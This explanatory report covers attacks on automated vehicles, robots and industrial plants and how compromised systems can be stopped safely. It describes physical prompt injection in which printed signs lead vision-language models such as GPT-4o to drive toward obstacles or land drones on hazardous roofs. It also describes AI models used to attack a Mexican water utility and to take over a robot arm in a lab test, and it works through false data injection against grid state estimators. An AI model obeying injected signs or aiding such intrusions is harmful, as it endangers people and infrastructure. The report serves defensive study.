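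Latvia's civil aviation agency says that the interference there does not endanger flights, but pilots are more worried about interference in general. Ron Hay, president of the international federation of pilots' associations, told Hunt that he feared crews would stop trusting safety warnings after hearing so many false ones. Another pilot said that colleagues sometimes switch off the terrain alarm. This may be the right response to a false alarm, but it also removes protection against flying into a mountain. Crews have so far coped well with interference by itself, but their record of safe landings is less reassuring about the harder case, in which interference coincides with an engine failure or bad weather.

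### Altered road signs

Attacks that alter road signs exploit machine learning. A traffic-sign system uses a neural network to find signs in camera images, and a carefully designed pattern can make the network miss a stop sign that a person would recognise. Researchers create the pattern by repeatedly adjusting it and checking how a network responds, then print it as a sticker or poster. The camera itself works normally, and the attack affects how the system interprets the images.

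In early work published between 2018 and 2022, three research groups reported success rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% for such attacks against the research models they used. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims that its attack consistently fooled the system in a commercial car under real driving conditions. That result, on one car model, doesn't show whether the same method would work on others.

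Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this on four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). They recreated the three published attacks, using two publicly available networks to design stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and network. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather.

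The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, they worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar systems. The method with the best published record failed on every car, so laboratory success was a poor guide to which attack would work on the road.

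Wang and colleagues suggest that the way cars store signs is part of the explanation. In three of the four models, a sign visible for only one second still counted as detected a minute later, and remained so until the car passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are n such moments and the attack has an independent chance p of succeeding at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is pⁿ. With a 90% chance of success at each of ten moments, the attack would hide the sign only about 35% of the time.

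The same feature makes it easier to fool the car into detecting a sign that does not exist. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and the chance of doing so in n moments is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each moment. With ten moments and a 10% chance at each, the car would store the false sign about 65% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes independent moments, whereas real camera images taken moments apart are not independent. Still, the example shows why a feature that protects real signs can make false ones more persistent. The road tests by Wang and colleagues covered only hidden signs, so their low success rate is not direct evidence about false ones.

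Storing signs also cannot explain all of the road results, because the one car that did not store stop signs resisted every attack, and the car whose stop-sign function failed did store them. Differences between the commercial and research networks may have mattered more.

The tests have other limits. An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, so three failures do not prove that a particular combination is safe. The researchers also measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether it would brake. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only four models. The results better support the conclusion that these stickers are unreliable against an unfamiliar car but can be completely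 reliable against a vulnerable one.

### Written instructions for a robot

Some experimental robots and drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model outputs a command such as "stop" or "proceed" based on images of the scene, and conventional software turns the command into movement. This gives attackers a new way to mislead the machine, because words on a sign enter the same model as the operator's instructions. This is a physical form of prompt injection, in which text or images placed in a model's input lead it to follow an outsider's instructions. Software agents in offices are vulnerable to the same attack through text in emails and web pages.

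In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a small robot car. They put a second robot car directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. They then placed a printed sign with an instruction to proceed on or beside the second car, and varied the lighting and the positions. Two general-purpose models separately interpreted the scene: OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

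| Model | "Proceed" without a sign | With the sign on the obstacle | With the sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

These percentages are the share of camera images for which the model produced the wrong command, not a count of collisions. Burbano and colleagues do not give the number of trials behind each figure, but the difference for GPT-4o is far too large to dismiss as noise. The sign misled InternVL less often, but InternVL was also less reliable without any attack, when its command was to proceed towards the obstacle in about one image in six.

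GPT-4o's written explanations show how the attack worked. The model identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. A better camera would not have helped, because the sign supplied an instruction that outweighed the danger in the model's answer, rather than hiding the danger as a sticker on a stop sign might.

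An attacker has to design the sign carefully. Burbano and colleagues used another language model to suggest phrases, tested them on the target model, then searched for effective combinations of phrase and colour. Wording generally mattered more than appearance. When GPT-4o had to choose a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, signs with well-chosen colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time. Good wording in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and the full method 72.75%. The attackers didn't need access to the model's internals, but they knew its task and the operator's standing instructions, and could query it beforehand.

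The landing task also involved a moving aircraft, though only in simulation. The drone landed on the safer of two roofs every time when there was no sign, but in 92% of runs it landed on the hazardous roof when that roof had a misleading sign, even though the drone's height and viewing angle kept changing. In a separate driving test on street photographs, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. People nearby might not understand such a sign well enough to notice anything wrong.

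These rates may not apply to the robotaxis now in service, because the experiment used off-the-shelf models with no special training for driving and no defences against such signs, and it did not include a commercial vehicle. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models might be better at rejecting suspicious instructions. But newer models could also be easier to attack if they get better at reading signs without getting better at judging whether to obey them. Burbano and colleagues think their signs carried over to new scenes better with GPT-4o than with InternVL because GPT-4o was better at reading text.

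Ignoring all text would be a poor defence, because a car has to read temporary road signs and respond to workers directing traffic. Requiring proof of identity could work in a home, where a robot can have a short list of people to obey, but a car cannot know in advance everyone who might legitimately stop it on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to decide whether an instruction is appropriate in its current situation. That is a sensible aim, but unless something else checks the model's commands, the same model that misjudged the instruction would have to make that decision.

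### How the attacks compare

The attacks differ most in what the attacker needs and how many machines they could affect at once.

| Attack | Access needed | Possible reach | Does it depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a connected car | A network connection and a flaw in the software | Every car with the same flaw and connection | No |
| Breaking into a Unitree robot over Bluetooth | Being nearby | One robot, or several if the attack spreads between them | No |
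| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | A transmitter within range | Every receiver in the area | No |
| Altering a road sign | Physical access to the sign | Passing cars with a vulnerable recognition system | Yes |
| Showing a robot written instructions | A place within the camera's view | Passing machines that use a vulnerable model | Yes |

For a large fleet, the most serious of these attacks is breaking into connected software, which could reach cars in many cities on the same day. Signs could also be used in many places, because someone could print many copies of one that works. Burbano and colleagues designed each sign to work across different scenes, and in the rooftop task the signs misled GPT-4o about as often in images that had not been used to design them as in images that had.

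The attacks also differ in how much control they leave the operator. An operator who notices that a false GPS signal or a misleading sign has fooled the machine can usually still send it a command, because neither gives the attacker control of its software. An intruder with full control of the software may be able to block that command. The driver of the Jeep knew he was under attack and still could not use the brakes.

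Some attacks are easier to fix than others. Fiat Chrysler could correct the flaw in Uconnect through a recall, and Unitree can issue new firmware. Airlines cannot stop someone else's transmitter, so they depend on instruments that work without satellites. Power-grid operators who receive false measurements need independent readings for much the same reason. If a robot takes commands from a vision-language model, a patch cannot simply remove its ability to follow written instructions, because the robot needs that ability to obey a road worker with a stop sign.

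## What have attacks on power grids, water systems and factories shown?

Attackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine, stopped a turbine in Poland, halted water pumps in American towns and destroyed refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food company. These attacks all hit conventional controllers, but many of the lessons also apply to AI controllers.

Operators can lose three things in such an attack. They lose view when their screens go blank or show false values, and they lose control when the equipment no longer responds to their commands. They lose equipment when it physically breaks, which usually takes longest to fix.

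### Blackouts in Ukraine, lost contact in Poland

The best-known attacks on a power grid were in Ukraine. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that the first, in December 2015, shut down part of the grid and affected 250,000 people, and that a similar attack followed in 2016. In both cases the attackers gained enough control to cut off customers. The article confuses the 2015 attack with Stuxnet, an earlier computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

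Attacks on a larger set of targets in Poland caused no blackout. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large heat and power plant. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, the attackers disabled the devices that grid companies use to monitor and control the farms remotely. The companies could no longer do either, but the farms kept generating electricity.

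That outcome was partly luck. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. The substations normally have no staff on site, so a grid company would probably have had to send someone to disconnect a farm.

The attackers got in through firewalls that were reachable from the internet and required only a password. Many devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some of the controllers, which made them restart endlessly. Newer versions of these controllers could check the manufacturer's digital signature before accepting software, but nobody had switched the check on, and a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway.

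At the large heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program designed to erase the plant's computers. Signs of an intruder there went back to March.

### A stop command used as a weapon

The attackers had more success at a smaller Polish plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, staff found that someone had switched the plant's PLCs to stop mode and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. A steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system shut down.

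Engineers need a stop mode for ordinary maintenance. An intruder was able to use it in an attack because the controllers accepted the intruder's command. The intruder then set a password that locked out the plant's own staff. The controllers were no longer responsive, in the sense used earlier, because they could not distinguish genuine commands from the intruder's.

The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity. But the recovery began at about 7.30 a.m. and the intruder stayed in the network until about 10.10 a.m., so they could have tried to stop the controllers again.

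The plant's owner at first blamed the shutdown on an engineer from the contractors doing maintenance at the time, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but erased their logs, and the analysis took more than three months.

The intruder had come from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. Any device on the network could contact any other, including a PLC at the heating plant that had a mobile modem and a default password. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route, and that similar networks are common in other countries. A plant's owner might inspect every internet connection and still miss a private connection like this one.

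Two articles link the attackers to Russia but differ on which group was responsible. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) gives the analysts' view that the activity matches a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* names Sandworm.

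### Water pumps in American towns

In late July 2026 attackers disrupted the controls of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The FBI later confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, a worker arrived on a Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump had stopped (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

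ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that Braham's staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. McLaughlin puts it at a couple of hours and says that they took manual control of the pump. Nobody lost water, because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. A 90-minute recovery used about 3% of that time, though the staff would have had less time if the pump had failed unnoticed at the start of a weekend.

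In Plymouth, officials found compromised controllers (PLCs) at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. They disconnected the controllers from the mobile network, which worked because people could run the equipment by hand instead. Lift stations tend to have much less spare capacity than water towers, so staff may have only hours before sewage backs up.

Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight, while eSecurity Planet's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack* found no reported effect on drinking-water quality in Minnesota.

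The attacks do not seem to have required great skill. McLaughlin reports that the attackers targeted devices connected directly to the internet, including some that still had their default username and password. Small utilities often lack the money and staff to secure such equipment. One Minnesota wastewater operator said he had kept remote-access technology out of his system because he could not afford to keep it secure.

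US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), but by mid-August the government had not officially blamed anyone. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that the homeland security secretary later told Congress that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iran criminals had targeted American networks since the war with Iran began in February. The article does not quote him blaming them for the July attacks in particular.

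### Longer outages and broken machinery

Also in July, hackers linked to Iran reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes the government as saying the wider energy system was never at risk. A grid keeps spare generation to cover the loss of a single plant, but the same attack on many generators at once would be far more serious.

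An attack on an Israeli food producer destroyed the compressors in its refrigeration system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that an intruder took valves in the system out of automatic control and held them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide. The intruder had also changed the central controller's password, so the operators could not use the controller to intervene. Rebuilding the system took engineers most of a week, partly because the new compressors did not match the old ones.

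Manual mode rescued the pumps in Minnesota, but at the food plant it let the intruder stop the automatic controls from correcting a dangerous setting. An operator's emergency powers override everything else, which makes them useful to an intruder too.

Attacks can destroy stock as well as machinery. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that suspected Iranian hackers raised the temperature of hundreds of refrigerators in European grocery stores to as much as 49 degrees Celsius. Operators can reload a controller's program in hours, but that does not repair a compressor or replace spoiled food.

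### False readings that agree with each other

In other attacks, the operators' screens kept working but showed false values. Help Net Security reports that a group thought to be linked to Iran has been manipulating displays connected to American PLCs since at least March 2026. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) relays similar findings by the security research team Unit 42, which says the group also rewrote the controllers' logic.

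Comparing several meters can expose a false reading. Grid operators do this with a program called a state estimator, which works out the conditions on the grid that best fit all the readings. Engineers write the relationship as

**z = Hx + e**

Here x, called the state, is the list of unknown quantities, such as the power flowing through different lines. The list z contains the meter readings, H is a matrix that describes how each reading depends on the state, and e contains the small error in each reading. The program finds the estimate x̂ whose predicted readings, Hx̂, come closest to the actual ones, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences. It then checks the remaining mismatch, z − Hx̂, because a large one suggests that a meter is wrong.

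Suppose an attacker adds false amounts a to the readings. Most choices of a will increase the mismatch. But if the attacker picks any false change c in the state and sets a = Hc, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c and the mismatch becomes

**(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂**

This is exactly what it was before the attack. Engineers call the technique false data injection. It works because the false readings match what accurate meters would have shown if the state had changed by c.

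In a small example, two lines carry x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 units of power. One meter measures x₁, another measures x₂, and a third measures the total, x₁ + x₂. With no measurement errors, the readings are 2, 3 and 5.

| Readings | Best estimate of (x₁, x₂) | Mismatch at each meter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | (2, 3) | 0 | Correct |
| 3, 3, 6 | (3, 3) | 0 | Wrong, but passes |
| 3, 3, 5 | (2.67, 2.67) | 0.33 | Caught |

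In the second row, the attacker has raised the readings of the first meter and the total by one each, which corresponds to c = (1, 0). The numbers still add up, so the check detects nothing. In the third row, the attacker has changed only the first meter, and 3 + 3 does not equal 5. The operator can tell that a reading is wrong but not which one, because an error of one unit in any of the three would explain the mismatch.

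Protecting the first two meters prevents an undetectable attack, which has to change the three readings by c₁, c₂ and c₁ + c₂. If the attacker cannot alter the first two readings, c₁ and c₂ are both zero, and any change to the third is detectable because the total no longer matches. Protecting only one meter is not enough here. If only the first is secure, for example, an attacker can still add the same amount to the second reading and the total.

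The same reasoning applies to larger grids. The operator has to protect enough meters to determine the whole state from those meters alone, which means at least one for every unknown quantity and can mean a lot of meters. Each reading also needs a secure path to the control room, because a compromised device along the way can alter the reading even if the meter is tamper-proof.

The attack is also demanding, because the attacker has to know H, which depends on the layout of the grid, and alter all the necessary readings together. Real grids follow nonlinear equations, so an attack based on this simple model would leave some extra mismatch, though perhaps too little to stand out from ordinary meter errors. The water attackers could change the displayed values directly, so they didn't need such an elaborate method.

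An AI controller that relies on the estimate would act on the false state. Suppose the first line can safely carry 2.5 units. If the true flow is 2 but the estimate is 3, the controller may disconnect customers to relieve an overload that does not exist. If the true flow is 3 but the estimate is 2, the controller may do nothing while the line overheats. Improving the AI's decisions would not solve this, because either decision would be correct if the estimate were true.

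A conventional controller would make the same mistake. An AI trained on past data might notice that the flow had jumped implausibly from 2 to 3, but an attacker could avoid this by changing the value slowly. Adding a second AI to check the first would not help if both receive the same estimate, so the checker needs readings that the attacker cannot alter.

### What carries over to AI controllers

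The lower layers of a plant remain just as vulnerable when an AI directs them. If an AI had been choosing the set points at the smaller Polish heating plant, it could have kept sending them to PLCs that were in stop mode. At the wind farms, the damage to the communication devices would have cut off an AI in the grid company's control room as completely as it did the people there.

An AI controller could make it harder to recover from an attack. The Polish plant and Braham both restored backups, which works when the operator has a copy of the program known to be good. An operator can do the same with a machine-learning model whose file never changes. But if the model keeps learning from plant data, its current version differs from every backup for legitimate reasons, and an intruder may have been feeding it false data for weeks. The operator would have to guess how far back to go, and an older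 version might not suit the plant as it is now.

An AI controller would also make an attack harder to diagnose. The Polish owner already had an innocent explanation, the contractors. An AI controller would always provide another, because a learned model sometimes makes odd decisions without any intruder. Staff used to such decisions might take longer to suspect an attack.

The Minnesota towns recovered well partly because their staff knew how to run the pumps by hand. If a utility leaves daily operation to an AI for several years, few of its staff may still know how to do this. The attacks so far do not test this prediction.

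Past attacks on conventional plants also did not involve methods that only work against machine learning, such as misleading signs and prompt injection, because fixed logic is not vulnerable to them. The record therefore likely understates the number of ways to break into a plant that AI controls.

### What AI adds for attackers

Attackers have also started to use AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cyber security company Dragos, examines more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

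The attacker was already inside the utility's office network and had shown no particular interest in industrial equipment. While using Claude to search the network, the attacker found a server that linked it to the plant's control systems. Claude flagged the server as an important target, although nobody had given it any information about the plant. The attacker then used Claude to try many passwords on the server, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

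Dragos concludes that the AI introduced no new industrial attack techniques. It cut work on tools from the usual days or weeks to hours, and it showed an inexperienced attacker what was worth attacking. Ordinary password protection held because the password was not on the attacker's list.

In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write tools against this widely used family of industrial controllers. The scripts imitate legitimate monitoring software and can read and change a controller's memory. The targeted models include safety controllers, which plants use for emergency shutdowns. The agencies describe the activity as reconnaissance and preparation, and report no physical damage. They believe AI has dramatically reduced the skill and time such tools require. The scripts still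 depend on known weaknesses, such as controllers that are exposed to the internet or have no password set.

A laboratory test went further than either of these cases. In Chantilly, Virginia, the American consulting firm Booz Allen built an isolated copy of a factory control network, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that AI models achieved all eight attack objectives the firm set. In the last test, a model took control of the arm and moved it. The testers told the models only which parts of the network to look at. The rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before doing anything physical, so the test does not show what they would have done without supervision.

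In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to acting inside the part that controls equipment. At the smaller Polish plant, the intruder was in the network for about 11 days before stopping the PLCs. The intruder may have been waiting for a chosen date, so the two times do not measure skill, but they do show how much time to notice an attack the defenders could lose. The Polish intruder left failed logins and network scans over several days, which a watchful operator might have noticed. A daily log review would not catch a 16-minute attack in time.

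In the laboratory, firewalls and other security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting on the equipment once blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. But the models often got around these obstacles. Like the Polish attackers, they relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' normal functions. A single SCADA server gave one model access to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had found, which suggests that limiting what each server could reach might have helped more than adding another alarm.

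Dragos and Booz Allen both benefit from concern about such attacks. Dragos sells a monitoring system, which the August advisory lists among suitable products. Booz Allen sells security services for industrial plants and advertises the Chantilly laboratory in its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*. It also chose the objectives and built the network that the models attacked, and a result of eight out of eight might mean the objectives were too easy. Dragos's finding that AI brought nothing new is more persuasive because it goes against the company's interest.

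AI can also help defenders work faster. Anthropic says a US national laboratory used Claude to reproduce attacks on a model water-treatment plant so that defenders could study them. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Anthropic has an interest in this result. A utility with two employees may also have nobody to act on the findings of such a test.

### Why destruction is still rare

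Attacks with physical effects remain uncommon. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall, another security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025. By comparison, the United States alone has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. The true number of attacks may be higher, because an owner can mistake one for an ordinary fault, as the Polish plant did. The year 2026 looks worse. The Minnesota attacks alone hit more than half as many sites as there were attacks in Waterfall's 2025 count, although Waterfall might count them as a single attack.

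The best explanation for the low number is that breaking a machine requires knowing how it works. Help Net Security draws this lesson from a review by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the cases involved familiar crimes such as phishing and ransomware. The intruder at the Israeli food company knew enough about refrigeration to tell which valve positions would ruin a compressor. By contrast, the makers of ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water plants, left the function meant to cause the damage unfinished, and an error made the program delete itself before it reached that function.

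Internet traffic shows a similar gap between reading data from industrial devices and changing it. Over three months in 2025, the network company Cato counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from these devices. All the attempts it found to change data came from one machine.

Paddy Harrington, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, argues that organised criminals avoid hurting people because they want money and harm is bad for business, while governments have to fear retaliation. Neither reason would restrain a government already at war, which may be why so many of the 2026 cases involve suspected Iranian attackers.

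Several groups now seem to be acquiring the missing knowledge. According to TechTarget, Dragos has seen them studying control loops and copying configuration files and alarm data from plants. AI could help them understand what they have copied. It did something similar on a small scale in Monterrey, where it recognised an important server. But that is much easier than working out how to destroy a compressor, so the case is only weak evidence that AI can replace years of experience in a plant.

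An attacker's lack of knowledge also protects plants against only some kinds of harm. Stopping a pump takes almost no understanding of water treatment, and an attacker who stops enough pumps can cut off a town's water. Help Net Security says nobody has publicly attributed the 2026 attacks on American water systems or the British power plant to AI, and the methods used suggest the attackers could have carried them out without it.

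AI controllers could weaken this protection in a way that conventional ones do not. A model that has learned how every setting affects a plant's temperature contains some of the knowledge attackers lack. An intruder who changed its goal from keeping the temperature down to pushing it up might get harmful settings without understanding the plant. No known attack has done this, but the risk is a reason to guard an AI controller's goals and limits as carefully as its commands.

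## When is it safe to switch a compromised system off?

An operator can safely switch off a compromised system if the system has a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without causing harm, and can reach that state without causing harm on the way. A laptop nearly always meets both conditions. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has a safe state, parked off the road, but has to cross other traffic to get there.

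Many safe states are also temporary. In Braham, for example, the stopped pump was harmless only until the water tower ran dry. Shutting down a heating plant in a Polish winter leaves much less time before homes get dangerously cold.

Different parts of a large plant may need to be in opposite states to be safe. Suppose a chemical reactor gives off heat and cold water cools it. After a fault, the chemical feed valve should close and the cooling water valve should open. An operator who suspects an intruder and cuts all power will get this result only if the engineers chose valves that spring to the right positions when they lose power. Otherwise the cooling may stop along with the feed, and the reactor may overheat.

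### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last column of the table adds what each one means when an intruder controls the machine's software.

| Category | What happens | If an intruder controls the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A switch cuts power to the motors at once | The stop still works if the switch doesn't depend on that software |
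| 1 | The controller brakes the machine, then a switch cuts the power | The intruder can interfere with the braking until the power goes off |
| 2 | The controller brakes the machine and the power stays on | The intruder can start the machine again |

Cutting the power at once is the simplest way to stop a machine, but the stop can be rough. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm may leave its programmed path during this kind of stop, called category 0, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path and loses power only once it is still. Heavy machinery may also keep moving for some time after the power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep everyone out of the area until it stops.

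A manual from the motor manufacturer JVL gives the standard's rules for emergency stops. An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, and must override all other functions in every mode. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motors powered.

If the risk assessment considers only ordinary faults, category 1 will often look better, because controlled braking is gentler on the machine and more predictable for people nearby. But an intruder could make the software that should slow the machine down speed it up instead. A separate timer can limit the danger by cutting the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the machine has stopped, but that still gives the intruder two seconds to do damage. Category 0 gives the intruder no time, but it isn't always safer. For example, a crane that holds scrap metal with an electromagnet will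 drop its load when the power goes off.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it enters a safe state after a fault. The joints of a robot arm, for example, can have brakes that electricity holds open against springs. If the power fails for any reason, the springs close the brakes.

A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. This usually requires spare equipment. An aircraft might have three flight computers that compare their results, so that two working computers can override a faulty one.

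An intruder can exploit both designs. A fail-safe machine shuts down when it detects a fault, so an intruder can stop it just by causing one, such as by unplugging a sensor. A fail-operational machine is harder to stop this way, but it is also harder for its own operator to stop. An intruder who takes over two of the three flight computers can outvote the third.

The choice between the designs therefore depends on which outcome is worse. A factory robot should normally be fail-safe, since an unwanted stop reduces production but an unwanted movement can kill someone. For an aircraft in flight, an unwanted stop is the more dangerous outcome.

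### How far a car travels before it stops

A car travelling at speed v that brakes with a steady deceleration a stops after v/a seconds and covers a distance of v²/(2a). At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a firm 6 metres per second squared, that gives

**time = 30 / 6 = 5 s, and distance = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m**

Each second of delay before the brakes come on adds 30 metres to the stopping distance. If an operator takes three seconds to decide to stop the car, it travels 165 metres in all. The quarter-second delay from Waymo's overseas centres would add another 7.5 metres.

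Cutting power to the motor without braking would take much longer to stop the car. If air resistance and friction slowed the car by a steady 0.5 metres per second squared, it would roll for a minute and cover 900 metres. A useful stop command for a car therefore has to include braking, and usually steering as well.

Drivers behind also need room to stop. A driver who comes round a bend at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stationary car and then brakes just as hard needs 120 metres. If the bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 100 metres away, the two cars will collide, even though the first stopped exactly as its operator wanted.

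A sudden stop can also hurt the people inside a vehicle. In February 2020, a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 7.1 miles per hour, and a passenger slipped to the floor (Smart Columbus, 2020). A slight deviation in the steering had triggered the stop. Planned adjustments would make such stops less common but would not eliminate them.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

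SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. A parking space is best, a hard shoulder is usually worse, and a live traffic lane is worse still.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the term "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify. He had been pushing for this for four years when Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco. He accepts that a car that relies on remote help belongs at level 4, the level at which a vehicle needs no human driver within its permitted area, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for that help.

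Smith has a good point, and it matters for security too. Without a floor, a company could truthfully report that every car responded to a cyberattack by entering a minimal risk condition, even if hundreds had stopped in junctions. But a strict floor might force a car to keep driving with software its operator no longer trusts. A car with an intruder in its steering computer should probably stop in its lane at once, while one that has only lost its data connection can usually drive on to a better place to stop.

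### Why a grid cannot lose generators all at once

Suppose a grid company finds an intruder in the controls of power stations that supply 2 gigawatts (GW), and disconnects all the stations at once. The grid has 50 GW of generating capacity on line and runs at 50 hertz (Hz), meaning its alternating current completes 50 cycles a second.

Customers still draw the missing 2 GW. At first, this energy comes from the heavy rotating parts of the other generators, which slow down as they give it up, and the frequency falls with their speed. The inertia constant, H, measures how much energy these parts store. If H is 4 seconds, they store enough to supply the full 50 GW for 4 seconds, or 200 gigajoules.

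The energy of a rotating object depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of the energy. That is why a 2 appears in the formula for how fast the frequency first falls, where ΔP is the lost power, f the frequency and S the capacity on line:

**ΔP × f / (2 × H × S) = 2 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.25 Hz per second**

If nothing else changed, the frequency would reach 49 Hz after four seconds. Suppose automatic relays start to disconnect customers at that point, to prevent a wider collapse. No control-room operator can diagnose the problem and find replacement power in four seconds. In practice, the remaining generators raise their output automatically, which slows the fall, but the company needs that reserve ready before it disconnects anything.

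The same stop can be more dangerous on a day when the grid has less inertia. Solar farms and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and normally add little inertia. If they have replaced many conventional generators and the inertia constant H is only 2 seconds, the frequency first falls at 0.5 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in two seconds.

A gradual stop is much safer. If the 2 GW comes from twenty units of 100 MW each, disconnecting one unit makes the frequency fall at first by only 0.0125 Hz per second, and the other generators can replace the lost power before the next unit is disconnected. But at one unit every 30 seconds, disconnecting them all takes about ten minutes, and the intruder keeps control of some units for most of that time. The operator has to weigh that risk against the disturbance a sudden stop would cause, and might start with the units where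 the intruder could do the most damage.

Disconnecting customers has the opposite effect. If the grid company cut off 2 GW of compromised factories or car chargers, the frequency would rise at the same rate.

### Systems that need a substitute

An aircraft at cruising height cannot reach a safe state in seconds. Even with its engines off, it needs working controls to glide, and it has to land eventually. An operator who suspects the flight software therefore needs another way to fly the aircraft. On many modern airliners, the crew can fall back to a simpler mode, in which the pilot's control movements pass to the wings and tail with much less computer processing. The aircraft stays in the air, but it is harder to fly and has less protection against pilot error.

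Switching off a pacemaker can also be dangerous. Without it, some patients' hearts beat too slowly or not at all, and these patients can lose consciousness within seconds. The pacemaker can instead switch to a basic circuit that paces the heart at a fixed rate. The fixed rate does not adapt to exercise, so the patient may get breathless on the stairs, but they have time to reach a clinic.

In both cases the substitute trades performance for simplicity. It should share as few sensors and as little software as possible with the main controller, and it has to be ready at all times. An airliner's simpler flight mode is a weaker fallback if the crew has not practised flying in it, even if the equipment works.

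### What happened when San Francisco lost power

A stop that is safe for one robotaxi can harm a city when many robotaxis stop at once. The two largest cases happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. Neither is known to have been an attack.

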